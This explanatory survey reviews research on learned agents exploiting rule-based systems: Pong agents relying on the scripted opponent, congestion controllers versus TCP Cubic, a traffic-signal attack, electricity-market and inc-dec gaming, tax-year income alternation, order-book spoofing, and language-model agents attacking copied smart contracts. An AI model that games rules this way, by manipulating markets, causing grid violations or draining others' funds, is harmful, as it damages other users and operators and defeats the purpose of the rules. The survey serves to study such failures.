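Teams in the Robot Air Hockey Challenge 2023 programmed a robot arm to play air hockey, and the organisers supplied a baseline controller as a practice opponent. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Orsula (2024) trained one agent only against this baseline. A second agent, with the same learning algorithm and settings, trained by self-play against a changing pool of up to 25 opponents, which included frozen copies of itself and of agents with other playing styles.

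Each agent then played 20 matches against the baseline. The agent that had trained only against the baseline won by 14.5 goals to 0.1 on average, and the self-play agent won by 6.1 to 0.2. But the self-play agent won by 14.3 to 0.7 when the two agents played each other, so their scores against the baseline did not show which was the better player.

Orsula calls this overfitting, and that seems right. Beating a practice opponent is consistent with its purpose, and any agent could have used the baseline's weaknesses. The first agent did exploit the baseline in the game-theoretic sense, since it had found a strategy that scored far more against it than good general play did. The self-play agent scored less than half as many goals, much as the nearly unexploitable poker program won less than half of what it could have. The experiment compares only one trained agent of each kind, but a gap of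 nearly 14 goals is hard to attribute to luck. The learning algorithm trains partly on imagined games, and the experiment also disproved Orsula's hypothesis that the variety in these games would be enough to prepare an agent for unfamiliar opponents.

*Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (Raghu, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) could test whether the problem was a weak opponent and whether training against a perfect one would solve it, because mathematicians have worked out perfect play for the game it uses. An attacker has pieces on levels numbered from 0 to K and tries to get one to the top. Each turn, the attacker divides the pieces into two groups. The defender destroys one group, and every piece in the other moves up a level.

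The defender's best strategy is to give each piece a weight and destroy the heavier group. A piece on level i weighs 2^−(K−i), which is the chance that it would reach the top if the defender chose at random. If all the pieces together weigh less than 1, the defender can always win. For example, if K is 3 and there is one piece on each of levels 2, 1 and 0, the pieces weigh 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, or 7/8 in total. If the attacker puts the highest piece in one group and the other two in the other, the defender should destroy the single piece, because 1/2 is more than 3/8. The remaining two then move up and double in weight to 3/4, which is still below 1. If the defender destroys the pair instead, the single piece reaches the top and the attacker wins.

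A perfect attacker makes the two groups as equal as possible. Raghu and colleagues trained defenders against such an attacker, then tested them against a weaker one that always made the groups unequal. The defenders did significantly worse against the weaker attacker, even though it should be easier to beat because the right choice is more obvious and destroys more. They had seen few lopsided choices in training, and some had not even learned that destroying a group with a piece in it is better than destroying an empty one.

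Defenders trained against a perfect attacker can overfit to it without exploiting it, because it has no weaknesses to exploit but they still see only a narrow range of positions. Defenders trained against an attacker that was also learning did noticeably better against the weaker attacker, although they had never faced its strategy either. As in air hockey, variety among opponents seems to have mattered more than their strength.

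### Watching the other paddle

The best-documented case of an agent that depends on a scripted opponent comes from Pong, Atari's version of table tennis. The computer-controlled paddle moves up if the ball is above it and down if the ball is below it, so its height is usually a good guide to the ball's height. An agent that sees the whole screen can learn to position its own paddle by looking at the opponent's.

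In *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Neuwirth and Riley (2021) describe building a Pong exhibit for visitors to play. They wrote their own version of the game with two scripted opponents. One always followed the ball, and the other followed it only when it was approaching and otherwise moved at random. Agents trained against the first script often won with the full 21 points, but against the second script or a human they did no better than random play.

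Neuwirth and Riley suspected that the agents had used the opponent's paddle as an extra indicator of where the ball was. A further experiment fits this explanation. An agent trained against the second script had never scored more than 15 points, but after the researchers tripled the ball's diameter, it learned to win and could also compete with a human. It apparently did not need the paddle when the ball was easy to see.

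Researchers cannot easily rewrite the opponent in the original Atari game because its source code is not public. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) instead changes values in the console's memory while the game is running. In its "lazy enemy" version of Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back, so the opponent's paddle no longer shows where the ball is while the ball is coming towards the agent.

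This component swap test replaces the opponent with one that is no harder to beat. Pong scores run from −21 to 21. Agents trained with PPO averaged 16.0 in the original game but −12.6 against the lazy enemy. Agents trained against the lazy enemy from the start reached 18.1, so the new version was playable. The human comparison was less informative because the few people tested played poorly in both versions, averaging −13.7 in the original and −12.2 in the new one.

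The follow-up was much larger. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested six learning algorithms, with sticky actions switched on, and reported these typical scores in Pong:

| Algorithm | Original opponent | Lazy enemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
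| MDQN | 20 | −16 |

Blüml and colleagues also recruited more than 120 people to each play one of 15 games, first the original and then a changed version. People did worse after the change in only two games, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man, so the lazy enemy did not make Pong harder for them.

A drop in score does not by itself show what an agent was relying on, because the same agents also collapsed after some changes unrelated to an opponent's behaviour. In the game Boxing, colouring the player's boxer red took PPO from 99 points to −1. Neural networks trained on one set of images may fail on almost any other, and the lazy enemy may cause failures only because it produces unfamiliar images. For Pong, however, there is better evidence that agents rely on the opponent. The lazy enemy changes no colours, an earlier study found that agents also failed when the opponent was hidden, and Neuwirth and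 Riley saw the same pattern in a game they had built.

The Pong agents' reliance on the scripted opponent is clearly overfitting. It is probably also a mild exploit, though that depends on how one describes the opponent's job. The script was supposed to be an obstacle, and the agents used it to make the game easier. But they did win at Pong, which the opponent was there to make difficult, and the only people harmed were researchers who took the scores as proof that the agents could follow a ball.

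Researchers often inspect agents with importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's decision. For Pong, the maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of an agent that understands the game. They did not reveal that the agents were using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball, which became clear only when researchers changed the opponent.

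IMPALA is the exception in the table. Its score fell by only 3 points, which is within the margin of error. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its way of collecting experience and updating its policy may help, but they did not test this. It was also a weaker player than most of the others to begin with, and may never have learned the trick well. IMPALA also held up in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road. When all the cars were stopped, which makes crossing trivial, DQN's score fell from 27 points to 0 and PPO's from 31 to about 8, while IMPALA's rose from 33 to 35. But IMPALA's scores still dropped by more than half in 10 of the 15 games that people had also played.

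*JAXtari* (2026), a newer collection of Atari games, makes tests of this kind easier to run by including the lazy enemy as a built-in option for Pong. Another option makes the opponent move at random, so an agent can never use the opponent's paddle to find the ball.

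## Do learned controllers exploit schedulers, load balancers and network protocols?

Most of the evidence on shared computer systems comes from internet congestion control, where learned controllers share links with software that follows published rules. In several experiments, a learned controller took most of a link's capacity from a fixed one, but none shows that it had learned on its own to trigger the fixed controller's rules. Agents learned to do this only when researchers had set it as the agents' goal.

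### How TCP Cubic responds to a lost packet

When several computers send data over the same link, each uses a program called a congestion controller to decide how fast to send. If together they send more than the link can carry, packets queue in a buffer, and once the buffer is full, further packets are lost. *CCLab* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) calls TCP Cubic, the default controller in Linux, "loss-based" because it treats a lost packet as the main sign of congestion.

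Cubic controls its rate through a window, which is the number of packets it may have in transit at once. Suppose a packet gets lost when the window is W. Cubic cuts the window to 0.7W and then, t seconds after the loss, sets it to

window = W + 0.4(t − K)³, where K = ∛(0.75W)

K is the time in seconds that the window takes to return to W. A window of 100 packets drops to 70, climbs back to 96 after 2.1 seconds and reaches 100 after 4.2. It then keeps growing, slowly at first, until the next loss.

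A rival that has the time of Cubic's last packet loss can therefore predict what Cubic will do until the next one. The rival can also cause that loss by filling the buffer, and Cubic will respond as it would to any other loss. If losses came every 2.1 seconds instead of every 4.2, the formula would lower Cubic's peak window from 100 packets to about 12. In practice, a second rule keeps Cubic from falling behind an older version of TCP, and with a round trip of a tenth of a second, it would hold the peak at about 37 packets. Even then, Cubic would lose about two-thirds of its bandwidth.

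### A warning about training beside TCP

In *Internet Congestion Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018) presented an early learned congestion controller, which raises or lowers its sending rate based on recent delay, loss and throughput. They first called it Custard, and a later version of the paper presents a successor called Aurora. In that version, they warn that Aurora might be unfair to ordinary TCP, and that an agent trained in competition with TCP might even cause occasional packet loss so that TCP backs off and frees up capacity.

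An agent that created congestion to make Cubic back off would clearly be exploiting it, because Cubic backs off to relieve congestion. This would slow down somebody else's download. The agent's gain would vanish against a sender of similar speed that ignored isolated losses.

Aurora's reward would probably favour the trick. Mbrice and Liu (2026), in *Fair-Aurora*, give it as

reward = 10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss

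with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction of packets sent. If the agent fills the buffer, so that latency rises by 0.1 seconds and 5% of its packets get lost, it pays 200 points, the value of 20 packets per second. If Cubic then gives up 60 packets per second, the agent gains 600 points in every interval until Cubic recovers. But the cost comes first, so the agent must care about later rewards. Jay and colleagues mostly trained Custard with a discount factor of 0, which would have ruled this out, whereas Mbrice and Liu trained their copy of Aurora with 0.99.

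Aurora was trained alone on simulated links, without any TCP traffic. A brief search of the preprint literature found no experiment that trained a controller beside TCP, rewarded it for its own throughput, and checked whether it caused losses on purpose. The prediction therefore appears to be untested, though the search could easily have missed a paper.

### Learned controllers against Cubic

Several experiments have instead put finished controllers on a link with Cubic. In the most systematic of these, *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) ran real implementations over an emulated 100-megabit-per-second link. A Cubic flow started first, the tested controller joined a quarter of the way through the run, and the researchers compared the two rates at the end.

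The researchers tested four controllers that learn. Orca combines Cubic with a trained agent that periodically adjusts the congestion window. Sage learned from recordings of existing controllers, and its reward included how fairly they shared bandwidth with Cubic. Astraea trained alongside other learning agents, with a reward for fairness. Vivace learns while it runs, without a trained neural network, by trying slightly different sending rates and moving towards whichever scores better. For comparison, the researchers also tested BBRv3, a hand-written controller that estimates the link's capacity.

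The outcome depended heavily on buffer size, which the researchers measured relative to the amount of data the link can carry in one round trip. That amount is 1.25 megabytes for a round trip of 100 milliseconds.

| Controller | Buffer of 0.2 times this amount | Buffer equal to it | Buffer of 4 times this amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | took far more than Cubic | closer to an even split | took less than Cubic |
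| Sage | often took more, but varied widely | left most to Cubic | left most to Cubic |
| Astraea | mostly fair | left more to Cubic on longer routes | left nearly everything to Cubic on most routes |
| Vivace | took less than Cubic | took less than Cubic | took less than Cubic |
| BBRv3 (hand-written) | took far more than Cubic | took far more than Cubic | fairer, especially on long routes |

Orca's behavior with a small buffer looks most like an exploit. In a further test with several Cubic flows, it reached almost 100 times their average rate. Mazilu and colleagues' simpler explanation is that a small buffer overflows so often that Cubic keeps cutting its rate, and a more aggressive sender takes the bandwidth Cubic gives up. BBRv3, which is not a learned controller, also dominated Cubic in small buffers, so a sender can evidently benefit from Cubic's back-off rule without having learned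 about it.

Orca's results also depended on which flow started first. With the middle-sized buffer and a round trip of 100 milliseconds, it shared fairly with a Cubic flow that was already running, but took nearly all the bandwidth when Cubic joined later. Mazilu and colleagues attribute this to Orca's measurements, since a controller that starts on an empty link can measure the link's full capacity and shortest delay. If Orca had learned to force Cubic to back off, it should have been able to do so in either order.

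Astraea and Vivace lost bandwidth to Cubic for the opposite reason. Both slow down when delay rises, to keep it low, while Cubic keeps filling the buffer until a packet is lost. Cubic therefore takes over the link. In these cases the fixed program benefited from the learned one's behavior, though it had not learned to do so.

Sage's training comes closest to what Jay and colleagues warned about, because its recordings included competition with Cubic. But its reward favoured sharing, and Sage gave up most of the bandwidth when buffers were medium or large. This suggests that how the reward treats a rival's throughput matters more than whether the training included that rival. Training an unfair controller alongside TCP to make it fairer would therefore create the conditions in the warning if the reward counted only the controller's own performance.

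### Unequal shares and harm

Mbrice and Liu found a much larger difference in throughput in *Fair-Aurora* (May 2026), but the paper is a much weaker source because it was the final report for a university course. They trained their own copy of Aurora and paired it with Cubic in a simplified simulator they wrote in Python, which does not model the full network software. Over 50 runs, Aurora averaged 9.5 times Cubic's throughput.

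They also measured harm, the fraction of its normal throughput that Cubic loses because the other flow is there:

harm = max(0, (Cubic's throughput alone − Cubic's throughput beside Aurora) / Cubic's throughput alone)

A harm of 0 means that Cubic does as well as it would alone, and a harm of 1 means that it gets nothing. This puts a number on the cost test. Mbrice and Liu compared the original Aurora with three modified versions:

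| Version of Aurora | Aurora (Mbps) | Cubic (Mbps) | Ratio | Harm to Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.03 | 0.32 | 9.5 | 0.243 |
| Penalty for taking more than a fair share | 3.24 | 0.25 | 13.0 | 0.327 |
| Extra information about competing flows | 3.17 | 0.28 | 11.4 | 0.284 |
| Four times the penalty for loss | 2.35 | 0.45 | 5.2 | 0.122 |

The original Aurora reduced Cubic's normal throughput by only about a quarter. Cubic must therefore have been slow even when it had the link to itself, at very roughly 0.4 megabits per second, so Aurora did not cause most of the ninefold gap. Random losses may explain Cubic's low speed, since a loss-based controller slows down even when a packet is lost for reasons unrelated to congestion. Harm also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.314, which was larger than its average.

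The penalty for taking more than a fair share made things worse for Cubic. Mbrice and Liu had designed the penalty for competition between two copies of Aurora, and they think the modified agent took more capacity when Cubic backed off. That would profit from Cubic's back-off rule, but none of the four versions had trained against Cubic or seen another sender back off, so they cannot have learned to make one do so.

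Whether a controller is merely insensitive to Cubic or has learned to manipulate it makes no difference to the person whose download slows down, but it matters for predicting the effect of further training. An insensitive controller may become fairer after training with other traffic, while a manipulative one would probably get better at manipulation. Researchers could tell them apart by checking whether the controller's bursts that hurt its own performance come just before Cubic cuts its sending rate, and whether those bursts stop when the competing algorithm no longer reacts to loss.

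### Backing off after a collision

Wireless networks have a similar back-off rule, and here researchers did train an agent alongside it. Yu, Wang and Liew (2017), in *Deep-Reinforcement Learning Multiple Access for Heterogeneous Wireless Networks*, simulated radio transmitters that share one channel. Time is divided into slots, and if two transmitters send in the same slot, both packets fail. In each slot the agent either transmits or waits, and it earns a reward of 1 whenever any transmitter's packet gets through.

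One of the agent's rivals used exponential back-off. After each transmission, this rival waited for a random number of slots, from a range that doubled after every collision up to a maximum. WiFi uses the same doubling rule, as *Carrier-Sense Multiple Access for Heterogeneous Wireless Networks Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains. The agent learned to get close to the best possible total throughput alongside this rival, without being given the rival's rule.

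Even a reward that counts everyone's packets equally can favour shutting out a rival that backs off after collisions. Suppose the rival at first waits 0 or 1 slots between attempts, and collisions can widen the range to between 0 and 7. An agent that never risks a collision has to stay silent, and the rival then fills 67% of the slots. An agent that transmits in every slot collides with all the rival's attempts and keeps the rival's waits long. The rival then tries only once every 4.5 slots on average, so the agent successfully uses 78% of the slots, which is a higher total even though the rival gets none.

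Yu and colleagues do not describe the strategy their agent used against this rule, so it is unclear whether it did this. In another test, three learned transmitters shared the channel with one that followed a timetable and two that transmitted at random. They saw that one learned transmitter could take every slot the timetable left free, leaving nothing for the other two learned transmitters or the two random ones. The researchers then changed the objective to the sum of the logarithms of everyone's throughput, which makes zero throughput infinitely bad. With this objective, and with the learned transmitters acting as a single agent, the transmitters' shares of the channel came close to the fair optimum.

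### Agents with an exploit as their goal

Search algorithms can find ways to trigger these rules when they are designed to do so. *CC-Fuzz* (Ray and Seshan, 2022) used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the most successful candidates, to generate traffic and network conditions that make congestion controllers perform badly. It rediscovered the low-rate TCP attack, in which short, well-timed bursts of traffic keep TCP from recovering after a loss. It also found a bug that made BBR stall permanently.

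Chen and colleagues similarly used reinforcement learning to train an agent that varies a link's bandwidth, within limits on how abruptly it may change, and earns reward when the controller under test leaves capacity unused. Cubic used 94.5% of the capacity when bandwidth varied at random, but 86.8% when the agent had trained against it. Bandwidth patterns that the agent had learned against a different controller, TCP Vegas, reduced Cubic's use to 75.7%, so the agent trained against Cubic had not found a considerably stronger attack.

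TCP LP, a controller that gives way to other traffic at the first signs of congestion, was the worst affected. Its use of the link fell from 85.6% to as little as 56.0%. Chen and colleagues found that the changes in bandwidth kept triggering its early back-off. This shows that reinforcement learning can discover how to trigger a back-off rule. But the agent controlled the network itself, which no ordinary sender does, and its only gain from the unused capacity was the reward its designers gave it.

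In *Reinforcement Learning based Cyberattack Model for Adaptive Traffic Signal Controller*, Irfan, Rahman and colleagues (2022) simulated a traffic signal at a crossroads where cars report their position and speed by radio. Every five seconds, the signal gives the green light to the streams of traffic with the longest average wait. A learned agent could report up to two fake cars at a time. Its reward was the total waiting time at the crossroads, minus a small penalty for the fake reports.

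Without an attack, cars waited less than ten seconds on average. After about 11 of its 100 training rounds, the agent had settled on a strategy that caused steady congestion. It reported around 1,000 fake cars in each round of 1,000 simulation steps, and waiting times rose sharply on all four roads.

This probably worked because of how the signal calculates average waiting times. The simulation removed most fake cars as soon as they braked, so they would rarely have counted as waiting, but they did count as traffic. If five real cars have each waited 20 seconds, their average is 20 seconds. Adding five moving fake cars lowers it to 10, so another stream with an average of 12 gets the green light instead.

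Irfan and colleagues removed the fake cars from the simulated traffic because a fake car is only a radio message and cannot block a road. They compared their agent with an earlier attack model that left the fake cars in, so real cars had to queue behind them. The earlier model caused longer waits on the straight-ahead lanes, but part of that advantage presumably came from this simulation error and would disappear on a real street.

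The signal's rule is meant to keep waiting times down, and the agent used it to raise them for every driver there. This is clearly an exploit, and the agent found the details by trial and error. But the researchers chose the victim, the use of false reports and the goal, so the study shows how well an agent can attack such a rule, not how likely an agent with an ordinary task is to start doing so.

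### Job schedulers, load balancers and autoscalers

There is thus very little evidence that learned agents exploit shared systems. It comes mainly from agents that researchers built as attackers and from controllers whose advantage over Cubic has simpler explanations. For the software that manages data centres, the argument relies on reasoning from its rules. An agent could easily find the exploit in the simplified scheduler described earlier, but that example is a calculation, and no agent was trained.

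Other components in a data centre also respond to signals that an agent could influence. A load balancer distributes requests among servers, often by choosing the one with the fewest open connections. An agent running one of these servers and rewarded for fast replies could hold idle connections open so that new requests went to other servers. An autoscaler rents extra machines when the existing ones are busy and gives them up when demand falls. An agent that did not pay for the machines could run pointless calculations to keep them available. Both examples are hypothetical, though someone may already have documented a real case.

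People have exploited such rules by hand. In 2011, security researchers described theft-of-service attacks on cloud schedulers, in which a customer's virtual machine paused just before the scheduler checked which machine was running, much like the job that leaves early in the worked example. The customer thus got processor time without being charged for it. These attacks are good evidence that commercial schedulers have had gaps of this kind, but they are no evidence that training finds them, because the researchers had studied the scheduler and designed the attack themselves.

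## How have learning agents exploited market and tax rules?

Markets and tax systems also run on fixed rules, and anyone who finds a gap in those rules can profit from it. Researchers have trained agents to maximize their earnings in simulated electricity markets, stock exchanges and a small taxed economy. In several of these experiments, the agents learned on their own to trigger a rule that paid them. Nobody appears to have shown this for congestion control.

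### Causing a problem and selling the solution

Grid operators have to keep an electricity grid's voltage within narrow limits. They do this partly with reactive power, the part of an alternating current that flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so operators have to buy it from generators close to where the voltage is low.

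In 2021, three researchers in Germany simulated a rural grid whose operator buys all its reactive power in a local market. Every 15 minutes, a program calculates the cheapest set of purchases that keeps the voltage within 5% of its normal value and every line and transformer below 60% of its capacity. These limits are absolute, and the program relaxes them only if no set of purchases can meet them. The generators must supply whatever amounts the program selects. They all ask for twice their costs, which gives

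payment per hour = €500 × q²

where q is the reactive power supplied, in megavars. A generator that supplies twice as much therefore receives four times as much.

The agent managed nine generators and nine electricity users, called loads, at the end of one power line. It could choose how much power each load drew, from nothing up to its maximum, but had no control over what the generators did or charged. The loads worked roughly like water heaters with a tank. They could shift their consumption by about an hour and a half, but their average consumption had to stay the same. The agent could see only the voltage at its own connection points, the state of its own equipment and the time. Its reward was the profit its generators made in the reactive power market, minus a penalty for instructions the loads could not carry out.

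The agent learned to switch its loads to full power at the same time. This lowered the local voltage and filled the lines, so the program had to buy reactive power and could not bring it in from elsewhere. It had to buy from the agent's own generators. The loads' storage soon filled up, so the agent had to cut consumption below normal for a while before it could repeat this.

The researchers trained 15 agents separately and tested them on about 12 weeks of data that the agents had not seen. Profit was higher with every agent than when the loads followed their usual pattern, by 323% on average. Each agent caused about 2,200 line overloads and 3,100 cases of low voltage on average during the test, whereas the usual pattern caused only three overloads. A second learning algorithm gained nothing in the same market, so a grid operator who had tested only that one would have thought the rule was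 safe.

This exploit is as clear as any in the research. The operator buys reactive power to prevent violations of the grid's limits, and the agent created a risk of such violations so that the operator would have to buy, which it did. The agent was the only participant that learned, since the other loads followed recorded data and the other generators had fixed prices.

It is less clear how often a real grid would allow this. The researchers tripled the size of every load so that the agent could affect the grid, which they concede is quite unrealistic. They also assumed that one party controlled both the loads and the generators and that the operator had no equipment of its own for supporting the voltage. They expected the market to be open to attack, but the agent had to find the method by itself. They suggest less rigid limits and a less heavily loaded grid could remove the weakness, but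 they did not test this.

### Selling power that the grid cannot carry

In much of Europe, the market for next-day electricity does not account for the limits of power lines within each price zone. If the resulting schedule would overload a line, the grid operator has some plants produce less and others more, which is called redispatch. Where the operator buys these changes in a market, a producer can profit from a bottleneck it expects, a practice known as inc-dec gaming.

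Suppose a plant's costs are €50 per megawatt-hour and the next-day price is €40. The plant would normally stay out of the market. But if its owner expects the local line to be full, the owner can offer power at €30, sell 100 megawatt-hours at €40, and then pay the operator €25 per megawatt-hour to be released from delivering it. The owner keeps €1,500 for producing nothing. The sale also worsens the bottleneck, and the operator has to buy replacement power elsewhere.

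In *Exploring Market Designs for Enhanced Flexibility Procurement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zobernig, Fanta and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to maximise a producer's profit in a network with six connection points. When there were only a next-day market and a redispatch market, the agent made 99.8% of the profit that an earlier mathematical model had calculated for the same situation. Most of this profit came from inc-dec gaming.

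The researchers then added two balancing markets, in which the operator pays for reserves that correct mismatches between supply and demand. The four markets run one after another, so a bid in the first can affect what the agent earns in the last. An agent that trained on all four from the start earned considerably less than one that first learned the balancing markets, then redispatch, and then all four together. The agent trained in stages still used inc-dec gaming, but it turned to balancing when the weather and demand made gaming less profitable.

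In another design, where the operator could use the same reserved capacity for balancing or redispatch, the agent's profit fell slightly. Zobernig and colleagues think the agent found it harder to trace its earnings to its bids, which made the remaining opportunities harder to learn. If so, the extra complexity is weak protection, because staged training had already overcome a similar difficulty.

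### Market power and collusion

A big power company has market power if customers cannot get enough electricity without its plants. It can then raise prices even if the market's rules have no gap. Collusion, by contrast, needs at least two sellers who keep prices high together. In a 2020 simulation, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that pricing programs could learn to charge high prices and to punish a rival that undercut them. Collusion between learners cannot explain the German result or the Delft agent's inc-dec gaming, because only one participant was learning in each case.

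An older simulation of California's electricity market is harder to classify. *Evaluation of Market Rules Using a Multi-Agent System Method* (Yu, Liu and Price, 2010) modelled 23 power producers that used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. Every day, each producer chose a markup of up to 16% over its costs, based on forecast demand and the price on a recent similar day. Over 184 simulated days, buyers paid 9.7% more than they would have if every producer had offered power at cost. The largest producer's profit rose by 47.9%.

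The researchers then added a rule that California was planning to adopt. The market program first calculates a schedule that ignores bottlenecks in areas with little competition, then one that includes them. If a plant has to produce more in the second schedule, the operator needs it because of a bottleneck, so the program caps its asking price at 10% above cost. With this rule, the extra payment fell from 9.7% to 2%.

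This is close to a component swap test, though the producers trained again under the new rule. It shows that most of the gain depended on the operator having no check on plants it could not do without. Yu, Liu and Price also conclude that the producers learned to collude implicitly. Their main example is a pair that owned 64% of the generating capacity in one area. On a high-demand day in one run, the pair favoured markups of 12% and 8%, compared with 8% and 4% under the new rule.

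This is weak evidence of collusion. A producer of that size might profit from a high markup even if the other bid at cost, and neither could see the other's offers. The researchers could have tested for market power by letting one producer learn while the other always bid at cost. If the learning producer still chose a high markup, market power would be enough to explain it.

Kell, Forshaw and McGough (2020) ran a similar experiment in *Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies*, using a model of the British market in 2018 with 60 companies and 1,085 power plants. Only one company, or one group of companies, learned at a time, and all the others bid at cost. Each group acted as a single learner, so the researchers assumed collusion within it rather than finding that it emerged.

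When bids could go up to £600 per megawatt-hour, prices stayed between £70 and £100 if the learner was small, but reached £170 to £220 once it controlled more than about a third of the country's capacity. When the researchers capped bids at £150, prices stayed at about £60 to £80 regardless of the learner's size. The experiment may overstate the problem, since the learner's reward was the average market price, used as a stand-in for its profit. The market's rule worked as intended throughout, accepting the cheapest offers first and paying them all the highest accepted price. The learner raised that price because it owned so many of the plants.

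### Alternating incomes to pay less tax

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) simulates an economy in which four workers gather wood and stone, trade with one another, and build houses for coins. Each worker's reward rises with its coins and falls with its labour. A run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, a planner, also a learned agent, sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. At the end of the year, the tax revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares.

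The workers learned to alternate between years of high and low income. In one example, the most skilled worker paid less tax this way than it would have paid by earning its average income every year. This was not tax evasion, because the workers had no way to hide income.

The trick works only if the tax rate on additional income is lower for high incomes than for middle incomes. In a journal version of the work, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) reported that the workers did not use it under United States federal rates, which rise with income. The planner's rates were highest for incomes between about 39 and 160 coins and much lower from 160 to 510.

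As a simplified example, suppose the tax is 50% on the first 160 coins of a year's income and 10% on anything above that. A worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 80 each year, or 160 in total. If the same worker instead earns 300 coins in the first year and 20 in the second, they pay 94 (80 + 14) and then 10, or 104 in total. The worker earns 320 coins either way, but alternating between high and low income saves 56 coins in tax.

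The simulation's version of the 2018 federal rates, in which one coin stands for $1,000, gives the opposite result:

| Tax schedule | 160 coins each year | 300 coins, then 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% up to 160 coins, 10% above | 160.0 | 104.0 |
| US federal rates, rising from 10% to 37% | 65.1 | 82.4 |

In general, if T(z) is the tax on a year's income z, moving an amount d from one year to the other saves tax when

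T(z + d) + T(z − d) < 2T(z)

This can never happen if the rate on each additional coin stays the same or rises with income.

The saving comes at the other workers' expense. In the first row of the table, alternating reduces tax revenue by 56 coins, so each of the four workers gets 14 fewer coins back. The worker who alternates still gains 42 coins overall, which is the total the other three lose.

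It is debatable which rule the workers exploited. The tax rates came from a planner that was learning at the same time, so they were not a rule-based component. But the workers' tax saving depended on a rule the researchers had fixed, that each year's income is taxed separately. A tax on average income over several years would remove the saving at any set of rates. The planner could also have removed it by changing its rates, but did not. Its schedule still achieved a balance of equality and productivity 12% better than that of a standard economic formula, so the schedule's other effects probably outweighed the lost tax.

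### Misleading other traders

A stock exchange's order book lists the offers to buy and sell that have not yet found a match. Some traders use it to predict prices, because a large number of buy orders suggests that the price will rise. A trader who wants to sell can exploit this by placing buy orders they intend to cancel, waiting for others to push up the price, and then selling. This is called spoofing, and it is illegal in the United States.

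*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) tested whether an agent would discover spoofing if its only goal was profit. The agent traded in a simulated market with 1,010 other traders that followed fixed rules. Five hundred of them made random offers around a private estimate of the stock's value, and another 500 bought when the price was below their estimate and sold when it was above. The other ten were fast traders that predicted short-term price changes from the order book.

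The agent could buy, sell, place bids slightly below the market price, cancel or renew those bids, or do nothing. Its reward was its trading profit minus a small fee for each request. For comparison, Byrd also tested hand-written policies and a learned agent that could only buy, sell or do nothing:

| Trader | Average daily profit |
|---|---|
| Honest hand-written policy | $517 |
| Learned agent that could not place bids and cancel them | $405 |
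| Spoofing hand-written policy | $48,627 |
| Learned agent with every action | $23,644 to $120,997, depending on the size of its bids |

Byrd had trained a detector to score spoofing from 0 to 1. Its average score was 0 for the honest policy, 0.842 for the spoofing policy and 0.755 for the unrestricted learned agent. Together with the profits, these scores are good evidence that the agent had learned to spoof.

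Nearly all of the agent's gain came from the ten fast traders. The other thousand traders did slightly better than before, probably because the fast traders had been profiting from them and no longer could. The agent's gain would presumably disappear if the fast traders ignored the order book, but Byrd did not test this.

Spoofing was easy for the agent to find. The agent chose from six actions based on a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it owned stock, and Byrd had already checked that spoofing with these actions was profitable. The fast traders also kept making the same mistake however much they lost. A real trading firm would probably change its program or switch it off, but perhaps not immediately. Two Norwegian day traders, for example, profited repeatedly from how one broker's pricing program reacted to small trades.

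In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) found a different kind of manipulation. At each of 800 points in time, the agent could buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. It could not leave an order waiting and then cancel it, so it could not spoof. A genetic algorithm used 15 million simulated runs to search for the most profitable sequence of trades.

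The best sequence bought heavily at first, which raised the price. The other 900 traders followed the rising price and kept buying, and the agent sold to them at the higher price. Mizuta had these traders base their decisions on the stock's underlying value, its recent trend, and chance. The trend could count for up to 100 times as much as either of the other factors, so the market was unusually easy to manipulate. The random numbers were also the same in every run, so the algorithm had memorised a sequence for one market, much as the Brute did in Atari games. The agent did manipulate that market, but the same trades might well lose money in another.

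Mizuta repeated the search with recorded prices that did not respond to the agent's trades, which is how traders usually test a strategy. This time the agent simply bought while the price was low. An agent cannot learn to manipulate others if its actions do not affect them, so training on historical data prevents this kind of exploit, at least until the agent starts learning in a live market.

Álvaro Cartea and two co-authors worked out mathematically when a learning algorithm that continually offers to buy and sell would manipulate the order book. They found that it would do so more often if it was more willing to hold a large stock of shares. Nasdaq data suggested that real market conditions could favour learning to manipulate. They also found that two of these algorithms could learn to collude by coordinating their manipulation.

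Language-model agents behaved differently in at least one test. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gave two Claude models ordinary trading tasks in a simulated market. The models sometimes traded with themselves by accident but never set off a spoofing alert.

### Taking money from smart contracts

All the agents so far in this section traded, worked or paid tax in simulations, mostly alongside participants scripted by the researchers. Smart contracts allow a more realistic test. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a public ledger shared by many computers, that holds money and pays it out according to its code. Developers often cannot change the code once it is in use, and anyone can interact with the contract. Researchers can therefore copy a real contract, including its balance, and let an agent attack the copy.

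Anthropic's SCONE-bench, published in December 2025, consists of 405 smart contracts that people had successfully attacked between 2020 and 2025. A language-model agent gets a private copy of the blockchain as it was before the attack and has to finish with more money than it started with. Ten models together succeeded on 207 of the contracts, and the money they took would have been worth about $550 million.

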